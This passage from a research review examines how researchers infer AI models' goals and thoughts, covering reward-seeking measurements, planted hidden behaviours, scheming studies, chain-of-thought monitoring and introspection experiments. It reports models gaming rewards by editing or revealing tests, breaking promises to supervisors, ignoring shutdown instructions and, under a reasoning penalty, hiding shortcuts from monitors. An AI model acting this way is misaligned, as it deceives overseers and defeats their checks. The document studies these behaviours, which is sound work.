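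Sometimes the training also doesn't settle what the right goal would be. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They found that it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, and the training rewards were consistent with both.

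### A maximiser and a minimiser that act alike

These interpretations assume that the agent is good at getting what it is after. Someone could instead say that the CoinRun agent is after the coin but is very bad at getting it when the coin isn't at the end of the level. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much the goal we infer depends on ruling out such explanations.

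One model divides an agent into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If a machine can serve tea or coffee and always serves tea, at least three combinations of R and p explain its behaviour.

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
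| 1 | 0 | Choose the highest value | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest value | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Serve tea whatever the values are | Tea |

In the first row, the machine prefers tea and is perfectly rational, while in the second it prefers coffee and is perfectly irrational. More observations won't show which description is correct. For example, if we add juice and the machine switches to it, we can give juice a value of 2 in the first row and −2 in the second, and both rows still predict the choice.

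The same trick works for any agent. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Reversing both an agent's reward function and its planner therefore leaves its behaviour the same in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

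Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior may not lead to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing the signs of both takes only a short extra instruction, so the two opposite explanations are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are among the simplest. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, which is also the objective that Hubinger and colleagues assign to a bottle cap. A sensible explanation of a person's behavior must also include information about the person's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are longer.

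Talk of preferences can make descriptions shorter. When two hockey teams swap ends, a description that includes "each team wants to score" needs only one change. This is a good reason to expect a short program for the players' behaviour to contain something like preferences. But it doesn't help with the reversed signs, because reversing them keeps the same division between preferences and planning.

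Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who infer each other's preferences must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't get from observation. An obvious candidate is that agents tend to do what gets them what they want, which Lewis would have counted among the platitudes that define "desire". If that is part of what the word means, a perfect minimiser of −R wants what R rewards, and the second row of the table describes the first in a confusing way. Partly rational agents are harder. When a smoker who says they want to quit lights a cigarette, we can't tell from the platitude how much of this is preference and how much is weakness.

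Langosco and colleagues build a similar assumption into their formal definition of a misdirected goal. They compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward, and how probable it is if the agent is just following a fixed rule:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules d

Here τ is the path, and η is how likely each reward or rule seemed beforehand. If the first total is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. A common choice for p_agt(τ | R) makes paths with more reward more probable, which assumes that the agent is roughly competent. The researchers tested the definition in a small grid world, where every possible goal was to reach a particular square. An agent that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved was goal-directed with a probability above 99.9%. For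 an agent that got stuck when its own starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The method worked well in this test, but the researchers had supplied the list of possible goals.

### Models with a planted objective

Researchers can also train a goal into a model and check whether a method finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams audit a model in which they had planted an objective. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the planting involved giving models beliefs about what reward models prefer, after which the models behaved accordingly. (Reward models are networks that score another model's outputs during training.)

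*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, some of them subtle, which the models are trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only exchange text with the model, especially those that use other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped. Some tools that did well in separate tests did not improve the agent's results. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

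As with implanted beliefs, researchers in these tests know only what they trained the model to do. *AuditBench* describes what it implants as behaviours, and a model might acquire a behaviour without acquiring a goal that explains it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model is probably producing a trained response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. An auditor who reports that it "wants to mislead Alice" would have found the implanted behaviour but might have described it wrongly.

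### Whom a model sides with

Højmark and colleagues study a version of the CoinRun problem in language models. During training, a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's outputs. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They change that belief, much as the coin is moved in CoinRun.

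They convey the grader's preference through synthetic documents, the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

Their early attempts changed beliefs about only one authority at a time, and failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. They therefore put two authorities in conflict. One copy of a model learns, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

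Δ = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double),

where logit r = ln(r / (1 − r)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Which style is better doesn't matter, because a general liking for double quotation marks would raise both rates.

To check the measure against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had worked least well on this copy. They may be right, and the copy had at least moved towards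 users. But checking the measure against known answers is a weaker test if researchers doubt those answers whenever the measure gives a different result.

They then applied the measure to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

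A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to about 4.2 in the late one. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

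The measure also detected reward-seeking in two models trained by others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied the models, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another language model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. This difference matched Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking.

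"Sides with the grader" therefore has a fairly definite meaning. It means that on a particular set of tasks, when a model has learned that the grader and some other named authority favour opposite things, its behaviour follows the grader more. Anyone with access to the model can test whether this is true.

A model might side with the grader because it treats approval as an end in itself, or because it wants to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish these. The difference would matter once the grader was gone, because a model that had only been protecting another goal would have no further reason to please graders. Even knowing that something was useful only as a means during training doesn't settle whether the system now seeks it as an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent got rewards only for opening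 chests, which required keys. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

The measure also compares only the authorities that researchers thought to include, and some other influence might be stronger than any of them. A result of zero is hard to interpret, since the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs, or the model may not have recalled them during the task. The measure does not show whether the model contains a separate goal, because a collection of habits, each sensitive to information about graders, could produce the same gap.

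Højmark and colleagues describe some internal evidence on this last question from Anthropic, which found that one of its models, Claude Fable 5, has an internal representation of graders. When researchers pushed the model's activations against this representation during training, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. But a representation of the grader is closer to a belief than to a goal, because a model can represent a grader without aiming to satisfy it.

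### Why animals are easier

Much of the interest in models' goals comes from people who hope to build a deception detector, which would warn users when a model is trying to mislead them. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test such a detector without examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and that telling them apart requires knowing what a model believes and wants.

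A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Neither needs a goal of causing false beliefs. A poker player who bluffs does have such a goal, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to call. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden might be trying to convince its owner that it needs the toilet, or might only have learned that whining opens the door. Whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical would be some evidence of which explanation is right.

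Smith and colleagues argue that knowing any two of belief, desire and action helps to predict the third. With animals, observers see the action and can make a good guess at the desire, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. They can then work out the belief. With a language model, observers often know neither the belief nor the desire. Training reduced the model's loss, but the model is no more likely to desire that than a frog is to desire spreading its genes.

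An example from Smith and colleagues shows how a single answer can be open to several readings. A user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3, a small Google model, gave a wrong letter. If it knew the right one, it may have been trying to deceive the user. But it often went on to explain that it had answered wrongly to disrupt the user's plan, which a competent deceiver would not do. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was refusing while still following the instruction to reply with a letter. They add that it might instead have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer.

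Models also readily play roles. When a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it lied in character and added stage directions about its posture and unwavering gaze. The researchers think it probably treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When a prompt instead told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was hard to persuade otherwise. Asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

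Højmark and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by planting the beliefs and observing the action, so they have to infer only the desire. This is the right way to use the triad of belief, desire and action, but it works only if the model actually holds the planted beliefs. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as well as talk, because a conversation includes no actions to compare with what the model says.

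They also doubt that a pattern in behaviour must have a single internal cause. A chess program may often win by moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could usefully prepare for this tactic even if the program has no representation of it and finds each instance by searching through moves. Similarly, "deceives its users" might be a good description of a model in which no detector could find a goal of deceiving.

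### Apes and schemers

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking repeatedly for an orange.

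Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. They say many rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't specify what would count as scheming, and describe results in words that imply intentions. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to. The researchers presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but didn't rule out that the models were just following instructions. In other studies, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task at all costs and to shut down, and sometimes fails to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model has to recommend one dessert but has also learned that another is better. The model might waver just as much, but its behavior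 wouldn't cause alarm.

They also compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly, even in improvised scenes, hasn't shown any wish to break people's legs. A model can play many characters, so they think it is unclear whose goals a researcher has discovered. The comparison is fair for studies in which researchers ask a model to play a part and report what the character does. It is less reassuring about a model with access to real e-mail accounts and computers, because if the model treats a real situation as a scene, its actions still have real effects, whatever its goals are.

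Their criticisms are about methods, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems. Some later work addresses several of the criticisms. Højmark and colleagues predicted in advance that the later version of o3 would respond more to beliefs about the grader, compared opposite conditions, and counted how often each behaviour occurred. They also cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on an actual task, with no story inviting it to, by putting code in its submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. Training may have rewarded similar tricks, which would be a simpler explanation than scheming.

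Terrace's simpler explanation of Nim's signing also relied on a goal. He suggested that Nim signed more or less at random until food or tickles arrived. Summerfield and colleagues liken this to AI systems exploiting flaws in their rewards. Terrace's explanation was convincing partly because nobody doubted that a chimpanzee wants oranges. Researchers who offer a similarly modest explanation of a model's behaviour, such as that it only wants a high score, also have to show that it wants one.

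## Thought: written reasoning, self-reports and translated activations

If a model had readable thoughts, researchers could read them to find out whether it only wants a high score. People use the word "thought" for three things in language models, and each seems to offer a way to do this. The first is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The second is a model's answers to questions about itself, including what it is thinking. The third is an English description of a model's activations, written by another language model that researchers built to do this.

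Written reasoning, self-reports and translated activations all consist of ordinary sentences, which anyone can understand without a probe. But a sentence can be clear, and even true of the world, without being true of anything in the model. Suppose a model has just answered "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Sense of "thought" | Example | What would make it false of the model |
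|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Before answering, the model writes "Canberra was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, so it must be Canberra" | The model reached its answer in some other way |
| Self-report | Afterwards, the model says "I thought of Sydney first" | No state representing Sydney occurred, or one occurred but had no part in causing the report |
| Translated activations | A second model reads the first one's activations and says "It is thinking about Sydney" | The activations carry no such content, and the second model guessed |

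The remark about a compromise is true of Australian history, so it can be false only as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### Reasoning written before an answer

To train a reasoning model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes text, often pages of it, followed by an answer marked as final. If the answer is right, training makes the whole sequence more likely. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, point out that this doesn't guarantee the steps before the answer are correct. They call the text "intermediate tokens", and argue that the name "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it and gives people false confidence.

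DeepSeek drew attention to a moment when its R1 model wrote "aha" while working on a problem. A person may say "aha" because something has just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that R1 has no such internal state, and that writing the word only makes its input one token longer. They are right about the effect of writing the word, but something in R1's activations made "aha" likely at that point. It might have been a state that registers, for example, a contradiction between two earlier lines. Researchers could look for such a state with probes and interventions. The word alone is poor evidence of one, since a model can learn from people's writing where "aha" usually goes.

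The readability of the text is weak evidence too, because people can follow R1's reasoning partly as a result of DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek first trained a version that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, then added training to reduce the mixing in the version it released.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text improves models' answers, but doubt that it leads to those answers by steps a reader could check. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes from similar doubts that it seems unwise to rely on the text for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that it corresponds to what happens inside the model.

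The usual defence of calling written reasoning "thought" is that the text often affects the model's answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before each token. In a long calculation, later steps therefore have to use results that the model has written down. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 340 for 17 × 20 and 68 for 17 × 4. A researcher changes the 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418 instead of 408, it used the written number. If it still answers 408, it may have memorized or computed the product already, or it may have detected the error, and the researcher needs another test to tell which.

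METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study which found that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. In one test, models had to solve a hard science question while making their reasoning look as if it were about a different science. Two Gemini models failed to fool a monitor in the basic version of this test. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a weaker model could catch OpenAI's o3-mini cheating on programming tasks far more effectively by reading o3-mini's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

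These results support the claim that the text matters to the answer, which Kambhampati and colleagues don't dispute, and the claim that it can inform a reader, which they do dispute. Neither claim implies that the text describes how the model got from one step to the next. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as an accurate description of the model's internal computation, but measures it through behaviour. A second model receives a question with the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. The more the reasoning improves these predictions, the higher the score. This is useful to measure, but reasoning can improve predictions without describing the model's internal computation.

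In practice, how accurately written reasoning reflects a model's internal process can differ from how useful it is to a monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied three models in two settings. In the first, on security flaws in code, probes and interventions gave evidence of an internal representation that influenced the models. But even with the reference answer, a monitor did no better than always giving the most common verdict. In the second, the models received a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor could tell when the hint had changed the answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

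### A penalty on what the model writes

If developers can catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning, they may be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions cheating. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor that does this to the training reward can produce more capable and better-behaved models while training pressure is low. Google has since described a run in which the pressure continued.

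Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

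The number of unmentioned shortcuts rose more than these percentages suggest. If shortcuts became 26% more common, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

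Google could measure this because it could identify shortcuts from the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer and fewer mentions of cheating and might have concluded that the model had stopped thinking about it.

Google's figures show that the text became a worse guide to what the model did, but not whether the model went on thinking about cheating and learned to hide it. Its activations may still have represented a shortcut as a shortcut while it wrote about something else. Or training may have taught it to write a certain kind of code without representing it as cheating at all. The figures fit both explanations equally well, and telling them apart would require evidence from inside the model.

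### When a self-report counts as introspection

Models also make statements about themselves, many of which imitate what people say. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done.

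Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They allow that parts of the elephant account might be accurate on a generous reading, since "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could correspond to activations that represent those characteristics. They still reject the account, because by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating descriptions by human writers.

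They do accept one kind of self-report, about the sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, then picks a token at random with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has an 88% chance at a temperature of 0.5 and a 66% chance at 1.5. A lower temperature therefore makes the text more predictable. The temperature can differ from one conversation to the next, so the model can't have learned it in training, but it can infer it from the text it has written.

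At a low temperature, the model described its replies as consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. At a high temperature, the same prompt produced an eccentric reply in which the model denied having a temperature setting. One correct answer proves little, because a model that always answered "low" would also be right at a low temperature. The definition requires the report to depend on the setting. Comșa and Shanahan hold that a report meets this requirement when a model writes something, considers how varied the text is, and infers the temperature from that.

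One objection is that anyone who read the text could make the same inference. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, mention an argument by Siyuan Song and colleagues for a "thicker" definition, which requires introspection to involve access that an outsider lacks. Another objection is that temperature is hardly an internal state, since it affects only how a token is picked after the network has computed its scores.

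Comșa and Shanahan deliberately chose a definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. Some psychologists and philosophers think that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting what they do and say. If that is right, requiring privileged access might exclude much of human introspection. But self-reports that meet only the weaker definition are less informative, because if a model can report only what it can infer from its own text, researchers who want to know its hidden goals could read the text themselves.

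*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) uses a stricter definition. A report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That state must influence the report internally, not through the model's earlier output, which rules out the temperature case. The model must also have registered the state as its own before reporting it.

Lindsey illustrates the last condition with a model that is being pushed towards saying "love" when someone asks what it is thinking about. It begins with the ordinary phrase "I am thinking about", and the push then makes it say "love". The report is accurate and the state caused it, but the model hadn't recognised anything about itself beforehand. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

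### Injecting a concept

The main experiment plants a state in a model and checks whether the model reports it. Anthropic's Claude models were the subjects.

1. The researcher asks the model "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it answers. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a list of numbers that stands for "bread", in the sense that adding enough of it makes the model bring up bread.
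2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that "thoughts" may appear in its activations artificially, and that this will happen in about half the trials.
3. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. In the injection trials, the researcher multiplies the list by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answers.
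5. Another language model grades the reply. The trial is a success if the model reports an injected thought before it has mentioned the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have about a one in twenty chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3%.

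Two further tests ruled out simple explanations. One was that the injections made the model more likely to say "yes", but they had no such effect on unrelated questions that it normally answered "no". The other was that the model claimed to detect a thought because this gave it a chance to talk about bread. But when another version of the prompt allowed it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported an injected thought in 18% of trials.

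Models often added other claims to these reports, such as that the thought felt too intense or stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that only the model's detection and naming of the thought have been checked, and that the rest may be embellishment. In another experiment, the researcher put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident, but if the researcher had also injected "bread" into its earlier activations, it said that it had meant to, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

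Training strongly affects these reports. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, later found no false alarms across a range of prompts, and concluded that the ability to detect injected thoughts comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers can also train this ability directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small DeepSeek model that learned to report injected concepts and then correctly named "volcano", a concept that was never injected during its training.

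### "Apple"

A model that reports an injected thought about bread seems both to detect the thought and to identify what it is about. Lederman and Mahowald tested whether these two abilities occur together. They repeated the experiment on two of the largest models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 words and tens of thousands of trials.

Both models could detect injections. Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama did so in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in several dozen trials without an injection. They were much worse at identifying the injected concept, which each model named correctly less than 14% of the time at its best layer.

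When the models couldn't identify the injected concept, they usually named a different one. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had detected even part of an injection's content, their mistakes should have been related to it, like saying "flour" for "bread". Instead, their answers resembled default responses to a request for any word. When asked to "name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%.

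That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama almost never says "apple" when asked for a word. Lederman and Mahowald leave the preference for apples partly unexplained.

Three more experiments separated detecting an injection from naming it.

- They put the injected word in the model's mouth at the start of the conversation, so that it replied "Bread" where it would have said "Ok". This helped both models to name the concept more than it helped them to detect the injection.
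- They stopped the injection when Qwen began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They counted words. "Apple" and other wrong answers appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Right answers came later, after about 43 words on average when the injection was at one of the later layers tested.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual but can't reliably tell what it is. In their explanation, a model answers correctly because the injection keeps pushing it towards the word "bread" until it says it. This also fits Lindsey's results, since Claude claimed to detect a thought before naming it. If this explanation is right about Claude too, the 20% success rate is evidence that the model noticed something, but not that it recognised bread. Lederman and Mahowald didn't test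 Claude, though, and Lindsey's best models may have better access to the content.

The evidence for detection also has weaknesses. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that a different model had received a thought, which it had no way of knowing, as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and said in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think that it detects something, because at such layers it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. But they have withdrawn their earlier claim that the models have direct access to the injection, because a longer prompt about the model itself lowered the rate of reports as much as a prompt about another model did.

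The apples are the clearest measured case of an invented referent in research on AI models. The researchers injected the state themselves, so they know that "I detect an injected thought" is true and that "it is about apples" is not. With libido or phlogiston, people could argue for decades about whether the word referred to anything. Nobody knows exactly what the list of numbers for "bread" represents, but the thousands of injections used lists for 821 different words, so they can't all have been about apples.

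Qwen's phrase "injected thought" refers to something real, but its description "about apples" fits nothing. This closely resembles Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", which on Kitcher's account sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to nothing. The correct detection also makes the invented topic more convincing, because a person who confirmed the injection would have some reason to trust the rest of the sentence.

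Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to a 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people also make up explanations of their own mental processes after the fact. If the comparison holds, a model that invents an answer may still be able to introspect, but its introspection can supply much less than the report contains.

### Models that describe activations

Researchers can give a model's activations to a second model, the describer, and ask it about them instead of asking the first model about its own states. In the simplest methods, the describer is a copy of the first model and needs no training. The researchers write a prompt such as "The name of the city is", insert activations from the first model at one position, and let the describer continue the text. Other methods train the describer on activations paired with questions and correct answers.

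Researchers have to take the right answers from something they already know, usually the text that produced the activations. A describer can therefore do well in training by working out what the text was. It is also a language model, so it can add facts it learned in its own training. Suppose the first model is given "United States", and the describer, when asked about the currency, outputs "the dollar". The describer may have found the dollar in the activations, or it may have found only "United States" and supplied the dollar itself.

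Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used three kinds of control to tell these apart. In the first, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, without the activations. They tested it on six sets of facts that earlier researchers had used to show that describers work. It was right 64% of the time, the same as a trained describer with access to the activations, while an untrained describer with the same access was right 38% of the time. With a second model, Ministral, the ordinary copy did better than both describers. High scores on these facts are therefore no evidence that a describer has learned anything from the activations beyond the original text.

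The second control tested whether the original text can be recovered from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct it, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Llama's average score was again about the same as the trained describer's, so the describers could have worked by recovering the text, though they may not have.

For the third control, the researchers gave the first model knowledge that the describer didn't have. They invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained the first model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. There were three versions of these data.

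| Version | What the people are like | Trained describer's accuracy on their country |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Each person's tastes and country fit their name | 72% |
| Shuffled | The same details, dealt out at random | 3% |
| Fantasy | Names and details are all made up | 0% |

The describer did well only when the answer could be guessed from a name. When it was given the activations of the model trained on the shuffled details, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what that model had learned. In the fantasy version, both kinds of describer scored zero on all six attributes.

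The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because a describer that has never encountered a made-up country might be unable to name it even if the activations represent it clearly. Li and colleagues therefore trained the describer on a larger set of fantasy people and details, with at most ten possible answers to each question. It then gave some right answers, which could have meant that it had lacked only the vocabulary.

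So they reversed the arrangement, so that the describer had learned the facts about the fantasy people and the first model hadn't. An accurate description of the first model's knowledge would contain none of these facts, so the describer should have scored zero. But the trained describer gave the "right" answers about 27% of the time, averaged over the six attributes, compared with 24% when the first model had learned the facts. Guessing accounts for part of both figures, because there were so few possible answers. Still, the describer attributed as much knowledge to a model that had none of the facts as to one that had learned them.

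The describer's answers were about the fantasy people, and the words "according to the model" added nothing to them. A labelling model connected the dictionary item for "Stark" with authority in a similar way. The danger is greater with a describer because it will answer any question, and its answers are often true of the world.

Li and colleagues don't conclude that describers are useless. They tested models with about eight billion weights, mostly on factual questions, and larger describers may do better. A simple probe on the fantasy data also scored only 18% to 38%, so the activations may not have contained much information to find.

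### Activation oracles

The best-known successors are activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained to answer any question about a model's activations. An oracle is a copy of the model with a relatively small set of additional weights. It was trained on about a million examples, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Karvonen and colleagues then used oracles on versions of the model that had received further training, without training the oracles on those versions. An oracle would be most useful in this situation, because an auditor wants to know what the further training has changed. Li and colleagues' controls also raise the most concern here, because the oracle has only the original model's information.

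According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the examples are conversations about activations, yes-or-no classifications, and tasks in which the oracle predicts the words that came before or after the activations. The last kind directly rewards reconstructing text. The paper lists hallucination, vagueness and the lack of a way to verify answers as problems with current oracles. It also says that reconstruction makes oracles hard to evaluate, because one that recovers the text can perform as well as one that reads the model's state. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger injection of the activations into the oracle. These changes should give an oracle more information to read, but can't by themselves show that it is reading the activations rather than guessing.

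Oracles may also miss concepts that are present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that differ only in which model supplied their training activations, and reports that some have blind spots for particular concepts.

Researchers already use oracles to ask about belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", meaning whether it thinks it is being tested or doing real work. The researchers sometimes force the oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", and they compare the scores it gives the two words. Because a language model may favour whichever option it read last, they ask the question with the options in both orders. If d is the oracle's real preference for "evaluation" and b is its bias towards the last option, the score for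 "evaluation" minus the score for "deployment" is d − b when "evaluation" comes first and d + b when it comes last, so the average of the two differences is d.

This removes one bias, but d could still come from something other than what the model represents. Many readers will say that a prompt is a test if it looks like one, and an oracle that reconstructs the prompt could reach the same verdict without learning how the model interpreted it. A forced choice also produces an answer even if the model represents neither possibility, just as the question about injected thoughts produced answers about apples.

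Researchers could apply Li and colleagues' first control here by showing the prompt to an ordinary copy of the model and asking it whether the situation looks like a test. If its answers matched the oracle's, the oracle would have added nothing. In a more demanding comparison, two models would read the same prompt, but researchers would have trained one of them to treat such prompts as real work. If the oracle gave different answers for the two models, it would have to be responding to a difference in their activations, because the text would be identical.

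## New words coined for what a model represents

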